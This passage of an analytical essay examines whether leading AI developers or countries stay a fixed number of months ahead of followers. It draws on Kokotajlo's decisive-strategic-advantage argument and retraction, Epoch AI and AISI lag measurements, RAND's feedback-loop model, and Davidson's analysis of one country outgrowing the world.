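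The lag would double gradually. When growth halves, the follower still has to cover, at half speed, the ground that the leader covered in 13 months at full speed. Its lag grows by half a month each month, reaching 19 months after a year and 26 months after 26 months. An observer might conclude that the follower was falling behind, even though the compute ratio and the ratio of horizons had not changed.

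The same compute ratio can give a shorter lead if progress speeds up. A 3.5-fold advantage in time horizon is about 1.8 doublings, which take almost 13 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months but only 6.5 months at its recent one of 3.6 months. These figures assume that a doubling of compute adds as much capability as it did when Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ, but it may now add more. Cunningham and colleagues attribute 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index to a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If a doubling of compute adds as much, a sixteenfold advantage in compute adds 18 points, which is a lead of about 15 months at 14 points a year.

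## Whether a trailing developer stays the same number of months behind

A fixed advantage in compute gives the leading developer a lead of fewer months when AI progress speeds up. Many people who argue about AI competition assume instead that a follower stays the same number of months behind however fast AI progresses.

People who make this argument often draw two identical curves a few months apart, one for the leader and one for the follower. Both rise slowly and then shoot up once AI automates AI research. The horizontal distance between them stays constant while the vertical distance becomes enormous. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a constant six-month lag produced a capability ratio of 32,768. Supporters conclude that one company or country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world.

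Critics reply that the curves stay the same number of months apart only because they were drawn on that assumption. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower may not stay the same number of months behind. For example, a follower might use AI to steal the leader's code, training data or finished models. If AI helps thieves more than it helps defenders, the lag would shrink as AI improved. The critics therefore want to know what has kept the lag stable so far, and whether it would still do so if progress sped up.

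### Kokotajlo's two cars

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an early version of the argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought no single project could dominate such a world, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

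Kokotajlo argued that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest of the industrial world could have conquered it. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, so a lead that short might be decisive.

He described a simple model to show how a project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything public. The leader is therefore the project with the most secrets, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage in secrets keeps growing.

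Leaks and spying could undo this, but Kokotajlo did not expect them to speed up 10 to 100 times, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a one-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas as before.

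He compared the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. This constant-lag argument holds because each car accelerates under its own power.

He then supposed that 90% of the leading car's acceleration came from a strong wind that pushed both cars equally. The wind adds the same speed to both, so it doesn't increase the distance between them, but the second car now covers that distance in less time because it is moving much faster. In AI, the wind represents public research, which every developer can use.

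If all progress comes from outside factors that advance both developers equally, a developer that starts three units behind stays three units behind. It takes three years to reach the leader's current position if both advance one unit a year, but only 0.3 years, or less than four months, if both advance ten units a year.

In most real cases, the leader's progress would come partly from its own discoveries and partly from outside. Suppose its own discoveries account for a share s, and each developer makes discoveries in proportion to the level it has reached. When the leader's speed is m times its starting value, the gap in level has grown by a factor of m^s, and the lag in time has changed by a factor of about m^(s − 1). The table applies this to a follower that starts three units and three years behind.

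| Share of the leader's progress from its own discoveries | Gap after speed rises tenfold | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (engines only) | 30 units | 3 years |
| 30% | 6 units | 7 months |
| 10% | 3.8 units | 4.5 months |
| 0% (wind only) | 3 units | 3.6 months |

In Kokotajlo's example, where the leader makes 10% of its discoveries itself, the gap grows by about a quarter but the time lag falls by seven eighths. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead during such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

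A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo said it might. In this example, both measures give the same answer. Thirty years of progress at the old pace is 30 units, which takes three years at the new pace, and only the engines-only case produces a lead that large.

Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of the transition would probably gain a decisive advantage. The calculation gives that company only 6 units, so it would need some other advantage too. He suggests, for example, that a company could use AI to gain control of its own government through lobbying and activism instead of having to defeat it.

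### The catch-up equation

The same reasoning works for the log gap, which is the more useful measure when capability grows exponentially. Let x be the log gap. Let δ be the leader's own growth advantage, meaning how much faster its capability would grow than the follower's if neither learned from the other. Let κ be the catch-up rate, the share of the log gap that imitation and spillovers close per year. Then

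dx/dt = δ − κx

If the two developers would grow equally fast by themselves, δ is zero and the gap shrinks exponentially:

x(t) = x₀e^(−κt)

Suppose the leader's capability grows eightfold each year and the log gap halves each year, so κ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If a follower loses six months, the leader starts out 2.83 times as capable. This ratio falls to 1.68 after one year and 1.30 after two. The lag is the log gap divided by the leader's growth rate, so it falls from six months to three after one year and 1.5 after two.

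If the leader has a growth advantage, the log gap settles at δ/κ, where imitation closes it as fast as the leader opens it. In an earlier example, the leader's capability multiplied by 8 every year and the follower's by 4, so the lag grew by four months a year without limit. If imitation also halves the log gap each year, the lag instead levels off at 5.8 months, with the leader 2.7 times as capable. An extra delay of six months would at first raise the lag to 11.8 months. The lag would then fall to 8.8 months after one year and 7.3 months after two.

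A follower may stay the same number of months behind for years because it copies just enough to make up for its own slower progress. A stable lag is therefore not evidence that the follower could keep pace without copying.

The equation also provides a test of the constant-lag argument. Suppose both developers' own growth rates double, so that the leader would improve 64-fold a year on its own and the follower 16-fold. The table shows where the gap eventually settles.

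| | Time for imitation to halve the log gap | Capability ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 12 months | 2.7 | 5.8 months |
| Research doubles in speed, imitation does not | 12 months | 7.4 | 5.8 months |
| Research and imitation both double in speed | 6 months | 2.7 | 2.9 months |

The lag stays constant if imitation takes as long as it did before the speed-up. If imitation speeds up as much as research does, the lag shrinks and the ratio between the leader's and follower's capabilities stays constant. Supporters and critics of the constant-lag argument therefore disagree mainly about how quickly followers will be able to copy the leader.

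Kokotajlo's original claim about leaks and spies implies that imitation would not keep up with research. His comparison of public discoveries to a wind implies that it would, because faster research also produces more of these discoveries. In comments on his review, he said he still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, but didn't know whether this would be enough to keep the lag from shrinking.

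A very short burst of progress would leave little time for imitation. In the earlier example with a ceiling, the leader reached the ceiling in four months. If imitation halves the log gap every year, it would close only about a fifth of that gap in four months.

The equation assumes that imitation closes the same share of any gap, but some advantages are harder to copy than others. A follower can adopt a published method within weeks, but it can't copy a data centre. A lasting advantage in compute should therefore be included in δ, leaving κ to describe how quickly the follower picks up methods, data and know-how.

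### How followers catch up

Trailing developers learn from the leaders most directly through published work. Developers can read one another's papers, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. If AI speeds up research everywhere, it also speeds up the flow of public results, unless the leaders stop publishing.

In his 2019 scenario, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition, keeping their discoveries to themselves while still using public research. He thought they could survive for about five years on money from investors, parent companies or governments. A company that sells its models can't be as secretive, because its customers see what the models produce and a rival can train its own model on those outputs, a technique called distillation. American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively,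 according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). China rejected the accusation and said many AI companies use distillation.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Two prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States: Yang Zhilin, now chief executive of Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, considers such cases unrepresentative. She cites research showing that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments.

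These figures make a large transfer of staff from the United States to China unlikely, but a few people may be enough to pass on an important method. Kokotajlo said that AI progress depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face, when explaining why he thought coalitions of AI projects would be hard to organise. If so, even one person who moves could bring a lot of knowledge, and would bring more if each month of research produced more.

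Developers that use similar chips, read the same papers and run into the same problems will often find similar solutions independently, and secrecy can't prevent this. But if each discovery takes the follower as long as it took the leader, the lag stays constant. Independent discovery shortens the lag when the second discovery is easier than the first, for instance because the follower already knows that an approach works.

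Reasoning models may be an example. OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. That is a short time to develop a new kind of model from nothing, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much DeepSeek had already worked out and how much it learned from seeing OpenAI succeed.

A follower can also save time by buying data. According to Qian, Chinese laboratories buy specialised data for the later stages of training, where developers now make many of their gains. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies buy data for the benchmarks on which they trail. Followers can see from the leader's scores what is possible and buy data to help them reach it. Buying such data may close the gap in scores faster than the gap in general ability. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably a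 narrower model than its leading American rivals.

A trailing developer that steals the leader's finished model reaches the leader's level at once, although it may not be able to build the next one. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took designs and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo argues that secrets are easier to keep inside an AI company than inside a national economy, and that the company would need to keep them for only a few years.

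### Lags since 2023

Epoch AI compared China and the United States on its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American score was last no more than one point above that day's best Chinese score. The average lag was the seven months mentioned earlier. The longest, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. These figures seem inconsistent. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points should take almost seven months. About 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released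 eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and re-estimates every model's score. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these estimates, so it can count as level even when its central estimate is lower. If Epoch AI instead required a higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months.

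In an earlier comparison with an even wider margin of error, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed at one point, when Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama was made by Meta, an American company, so the open-weight lag doesn't always show how far behind Chinese developers are.

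The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses its own tests to measure a narrower ability, cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

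| Measurement | Who trails | When the follower counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | Within one index point | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Ahead in at least 5% of estimates | 4 months on average |
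| Epoch AI, same period | Open-weight models | Higher central estimate | 6 months on average |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open-weight models | Similar results on cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Open-weight models | Similar results on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two averages for open-weight models suggest that the lag has stayed the same or grown slightly, while AISI found that it had shortened. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses external data, also found that the lag had shortened over two years, to between four and eight months. Both trends could be real, because the estimates cover different periods and cybersecurity may differ from other abilities.

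### The lag after progress sped up in 2024

In April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. If Chinese developers had stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in points should have nearly doubled. A constant gap in points should instead have reduced the lag in months by almost half.

The time Chinese developers needed to match particular American models fell. A Chinese model took 14 months to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it on Epoch AI's scores nine months later, in January 2026. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release. These comparisons use central estimates, and the uncertainty around each score is several points wide.

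The gap in points, however, has grown. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4o about 128, a difference of roughly 3 points, or about five months of progress at the old pace of 8 points a year. By early 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is close to the gap between China and the United States, was 8 points, or almost seven months at the new pace.

The two methods disagree because the best American score rose by only 2 or 3 points in the 14 months after GPT-4. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, but by then they were not far behind the best model. The lag was mostly the result of slow American progress.

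The larger gap in points fits a roughly constant lag in months better than a constant gap in points. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on a single change of pace, and Chinese developers' spending and access to chips may have changed over the same two years. It also doesn't show what would happen if progress became ten times faster. Copying might not keep up, or it might speed up too.

### Small score differences and long lags

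*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) reported two assessments that seem to contradict each other. According to Stanford University's AI Index Report, Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

A small difference in scores can represent many months of progress. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 on a leaderboard and the best Chinese model has 1,460, which is 2.7% lower. If the best rating rises by about 70 points a year, those 40 points represent about seven months.

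The ratings have an arbitrary zero point, as does Epoch AI's index. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise the percentage difference to 8% but leave the lag at seven months. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 40-point advantage means winning about 56% of comparisons.

A customer choosing a chatbot might reasonably say the American lead had disappeared, since the Chinese model would win 44% of the time. But someone repairing software flaws might still have seven months before rival models can find them.

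Rankings can make a lead seem to appear or disappear even faster, because they show how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in July 2026, shortly after its release. By mid-September it was ninth, according to the Associated Press. Newer models from four American companies had overtaken it.

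### What release dates hide

Between the follower's releases, its best score stays fixed while the leader's existing models age, so the measured lag usually grows by one day every day. It drops when the follower releases a better model. Measuring the lag just before a Chinese release will therefore give a higher figure than measuring it the week after.

Developers may also have a capability before they release it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so Kimi K2.5 passed o3 nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement.

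If both developers wait equally long before releasing a model, the wait doesn't change the measured lag. But if the leader uses its models internally for three months before selling them and the follower releases immediately, a seven-month lag between public releases is really a ten-month lag. Epoch AI warns that leading American companies don't always release their most capable models. If companies stopped making their progress public, as Kokotajlo imagined, the public lag could shrink to zero while the real lag grew.

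Public benchmark scores can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. According to Epoch AI, these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. AISI's results suggest that this does not account for most of the progress, since its own cyber tests gave lags of only four to seven months, though those tests covered only one kind of ability.

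A measured lag also covers only the advances that the trailing developer has already matched. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

### Reports of a wider gap in late 2026

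By late November, some reports suggested that Chinese developers' lag had begun to grow. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and reports that the lag could reach nine months. The higher figure is more a forecast than a measurement, because it depends partly on whether American companies succeed in preventing distillation. The same article cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average lag since 2023.

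The clearest sign of change is on Artificial Analysis's index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method, because some of the tests Artificial Analysis added lowered the Chinese models' relative position.

When the leader speeds up, the score gap grows under a constant lag, so even a real increase in the gap would not prove that the lag had lengthened. The lag will have lengthened only if Chinese developers take more than the usual seven months to match Claude Fable 5.2.

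## Whether being ahead makes a developer faster

A lead can also widen because being ahead helps the leader improve faster. A follower that lost a few months would then keep falling further behind after the delay ended, even if it worked as hard as before.

Three feedback loops could make the leading developer faster. In the research loop, better AI does more of the work of building the next model, so the developer with the best model gets its next improvement sooner. In the learning loop, customers run into a model's failures, the developer trains on what it learns from those failures, and the improved model attracts more customers. In the income loop, a better model earns more money, which the developer uses to buy chips for research and for serving more customers.

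Loops like these speed up every developer that has them, so their existence doesn't show that the lead grows. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of its own AI. This is evidence for the research loop, but OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's models in the same way. The lead widens only if the leader gains more from its loops than the follower gains from its own loops and from copying.

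### RAND's model

A RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, has the same title as the essay that summarises it and combines the three loops in one model. It describes two economies, a leader and a follower, at a time when AI can do any job a person can do. It tracks three log gaps between them. Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, Δz is the gap in how widely each economy uses AI, and Δh is the gap in hardware. They change as follows:

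dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are temporary advantages that come from outside the loops, such as better research institutions or lighter regulation. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much use increases as technology improves. Δy is the income gap, and μ measures how much of it turns into extra hardware. The term with τ slows the spread of AI when it outpaces the hardware. In that case, the model also replaces Δz with Δh in the first equation, because a developer learns only from systems that run.

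The λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. λz and λh are always negative, so gaps in use and hardware shrink unless something else maintains them. If λx is negative, copying closes the technology gap, as in the catch-up equation. If it is positive, the leader's better technology speeds up its own research by more than copying helps the follower, so a larger gap grows faster.

Suppose the leader starts with a log gap of 0.25, which makes its technology 28% better, and no other term in the first equation matters. The table shows how λx changes this gap.

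| λx | What happens to the log gap | Ratio after 20 years | Time to a hundredfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Halves every 2.8 years | 1.002 | Never |
| 0 | Stays constant | 1.28 | Never |
| 0.1 | Doubles every 6.9 years | 6.3 | 29 years |
| 0.5 | Doubles every 1.4 years | Far above 100 | 5.8 years |

Sytsma counts any run with λx above zero as an intelligence explosion. This is a loose use of the term, since a λx of 0.01 would double the gap only every 69 years.

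### How shrinking gaps can grow together

The lead can grow even when λx is negative. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would halve every 3.5 years by itself. Suppose also that β and ρ are both 0.3, and that the two gaps are equal. Each gap then loses 20% a year to copying and gains 30% a year from the other gap. Both grow by 10% a year, so they double every 6.9 years, as if λx were 0.1 and nothing else mattered. In general, the learning loop outweighs copying when hardware is plentiful and

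βρ > λxλz

If hardware is scarce, the leader can't use AI more widely just because its technology improves. It has to buy more hardware first, so the income loop matters more. When investment responds quickly to profits, this loop outweighs copying if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A lead can meet this condition and still grow very slowly. With β at 0.5, μ at 0.05, λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.2, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead grows, but it takes about 85 years to double. A policymaker could safely treat such a lead as stable, although it counts as diverging in the model.

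### Decisive strategic and economic advantage

Sytsma proposes the idea of a decisive economic advantage, a counterpart to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". A country has a decisive economic advantage when feedback widens its lead faster than the follower can respond, so that no realistic effort by the follower would restore the balance in time to matter. It depends on whether the lead is growing as well as on its size.

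A country with this advantage may still be unable to coerce others. A much richer country might face a rival with nuclear weapons, and the model doesn't include armies or alliances. A country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without decades of faster economic growth if it could disarm its rival at once.

To identify the extreme cases, Sytsma counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If such a leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income. If the two started with equal incomes, the ratio would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 100 in 20 years.

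### What a head start does in the simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* reports 4,000 runs of the model, with most values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the outside advantages φ, ξ and ψ operate in full, and then they fade. Sytsma draws a value between 0 and 1 for each advantage. An advantage of 0.5 lasting one year would put the leader about 65% ahead on that measure, and an advantage of 1 lasting two years would put it about seven times ahead.

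A 24-month head start is therefore a period in which the leader gains ground for reasons outside the loops. The resulting lag need not be 24 months, because it depends on how much ground the leader gains and how fast the technology is moving.

The share of runs that converge stays between 20.0% and 23.6% whatever the length of the head start. That length has a much larger effect on how many runs reach a hundredfold income gap.

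| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

With fast investment, each economy quickly builds the factories and equipment its technology can use, while with slow investment it builds them gradually out of savings.

A longer head start makes the initial gap larger but doesn't change whether it grows, which depends on the feedback terms. If λx is the only feedback, multiplying the initial log gap by eight makes a hundredfold lead arrive ln 8/λx years earlier, which is about four years if λx is 0.5 and 21 years if λx is 0.1. With a longer head start, many more slowly diverging runs therefore reach a hundredfold lead within a 20-year simulation.

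The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the settings, diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs is only about 30% higher than the follower's on average. Many of the leads that the model classifies as self-reinforcing would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary income differences between rich countries.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) have λx above zero. The income loop drives 80 of the remaining runs, and the learning loop drives the other two. The learning loop rarely produces a hundredfold gap by itself because the leader runs short of hardware as it expands its use of AI, and further growth then depends on income. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years when λx is above zero and 14.5 years when it is not.

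### Why the shares are not probabilities

The essay concludes from these results that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", but the results depend heavily on the share of runs in which research is self-reinforcing. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are above zero, and in this model a positive λx always makes the gap diverge. At most 37.5% of the runs could have converged, and somewhat more than half of those did.

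Runs reach a hundredfold gap far more often when λx is positive. λx should be positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 draws, and 1,942 of those runs, or roughly 78%, reach the gap. It should be negative in about 1,500, and only 82 of those runs, or 5 to 6%, reach it. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that λx is positive, but accepts the rest of the model, should expect a hundredfold gap with a probability of about 27%. At a 10% chance, the probability is 13%.

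Even these figures depend on ranges with little evidence behind them. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for β and ρ and draws both uniformly from 0 to 1. If λx and λz take middling values of −0.15 and −0.225, about 85% of draws satisfy the condition for the learning loop to outweigh copying. The hardware shortage then holds back most of these runs. If learning from customers helps much less than the model assumes, fewer runs would start to diverge.

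Sytsma bases the upper limit of λx on the intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson describe. He starts with their estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. If automated research makes software progress four times as fast, a leader that is the only one to have automated its research gains an extra 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this gain matters for the broader quality of technology and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. This leaves about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. Studies of past AI progress support using a half, but he gives no evidence for the quarter.

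He also assigns the result to the wrong term. The calculation gives how much the log gap widens each year, whatever its current size, while λx is how much it widens for each unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the log gap is 1, meaning the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. The calculated advantage belongs in φ, the temporary advantage from outside the loops.

The difference matters most when the follower also automates its research. If it does so six months after the leader, a constant advantage of 0.5 a year adds 0.25 to the log gap, a lead of about 28%, and then the gap stops growing. With a λx of 0.5, the gap keeps doubling every 1.4 years even after both sides have automated their research.

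A positive λx also requires the leader's own growth to keep accelerating. Unless the follower's technology gets worse, the log gap can't widen faster than the leader advances. If the follower stays a fixed, short time behind, the leader's percentage growth rate has to rise in proportion to the log gap. Over 20 years, this rate would rise about sevenfold with a λx of 0.1 and about 22,000-fold with a λx of 0.5. Sytsma holds λx constant for the whole period and acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but remain finite, rather than growing without limit.

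The model is more useful for comparing the loops than for estimating how likely a runaway lead is. In the model, the income loop can sustain a lead without an intelligence explosion, but it rarely produces a hundredfold gap within 20 years, even with generous assumptions.

### Whether the follower can interrupt the loops

Sytsma also tests two packages of policies that a follower could use once the leader's income is five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more hardware. Ecosystem containment limits the leader's sales in other countries, for example through rules on which suppliers governments may use. He reruns only the cases that reached a hundredfold gap without intervention. The table shows how often each package prevents that gap within the 20 years.

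| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong denial is more likely to prevent the gap if the follower acts earlier. If the follower intervenes well before the fivefold mark, strong denial prevents the gap in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion.

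The columns differ partly because of how Sytsma represents the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while λx in the explosion runs can be as high as 0.5, so the policy brings λx below zero in only about one in eight of the positive draws. A policy that denied the leader most of its chips might slow automated research much more. The percentages for runs without an explosion are also based on only about 80 cases.

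### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Sytsma's two economies don't trade with anyone else, and neither do the countries in Forethought's model of accelerating growth. In that model, the largest economy pulls away from the others without using military force. Tom Davidson, who developed the model, also considers what trade would change.

Trade complicates the argument because countries that trade grow as a unit. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc that produces the remaining 75%, and under accelerating growth that bloc would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by itself.

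Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is too large to rise eightfold, but American output could grow eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would bring the share to 73%. A group of countries could also cooperate, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

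However, no country makes everything it needs. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. The country could also cut its trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to cut it.

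This reply assumes that the end of trade would hurt both sides equally. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production and the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would produce the same amount. The outcome depends on which side can replace the missing goods sooner. Better AI might help the leader do so, but the rest of the world would have more of the existing factories.

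Davidson is more worried about the spread of technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed. He thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, which included a graph of how the model improved with more computing time, made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy robots or other machines and take them apart.

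AI might even increase diffusion, because it is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, an American AI system instructs workers at a German factory that makes robots, and those robots build more robots in Germany. If several American companies compete to sell this service, the factory's owners may keep most of the profit.

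To stop this, an American government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies, and Chinese companies might win those customers instead. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would do this to authoritarian countries by extending current chip controls. He says diffusion is the part of the argument he is least sure about.

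The *Decisive Economic Advantage* essay responds to diffusion differently, arguing that the technology could spread while the income gap kept growing. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match leading American models with much less compute, but China still had fewer data centres and customers than the United States. This can happen in Sytsma's model, but it corresponds to the runs with λx below zero, and only 5 to 6% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap.

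Another objection is that a trading bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold it together, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could prevent a breakaway.

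Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks is unlikely but possible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. Suppose it then acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital and had nine months before a rival caught up. If this capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. But Davidson estimates that once AI matches human abilities, capital would double about once a year. At that rate, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

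### Leapfrogging

A follower can also overtake the leader by finding a better method. Sytsma's equations exclude this because they treat innovation as smooth and predictable, though he notes that real breakthroughs could cause sudden jumps. His simulations start the leader ahead of the follower, or level with it, in technology, use and hardware. They never include a country that leads in models but trails in building power stations or putting AI to work. Yet his essay suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

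Leapfrogging becomes harder as a self-reinforcing lead grows. Suppose the leader has a log gap of 0.25 and the follower might discover a method that improves its technology by 0.5 on the same scale, or about 65%. With λx at 0.1, the discovery would put the follower ahead if it came within 6.9 years. With λx at 0.5, it would have to come within 1.4 years. The leader's better AI may also make the leader more likely to find the method first.

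But if the follower gets ahead, feedback starts to widen the follower's lead. Strong feedback therefore increases the eventual winner's lead but doesn't guarantee that today's leader wins. Early in such a contest, a lucky discovery could matter more than a delay of a few months.

### How often the leading model changes

If being ahead made AI companies much faster, each leader should become harder to overtake. Epoch AI measured how long models stay at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

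These figures count changes in the leading model, so they exaggerate how often the leading company changed. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and together the two led for 194 days. OpenAI also led from April to November 2025 with several successive models. Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, even when the difference is not statistically significant.

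Companies would also trade the lead often if they advanced at the same speed but released models at different times. Two companies that each release a model every four months, two months apart, could alternate in the lead indefinitely without either gaining ground. The record therefore shows that leads between companies have mostly been short compared with the time between releases. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if one company got a year ahead.

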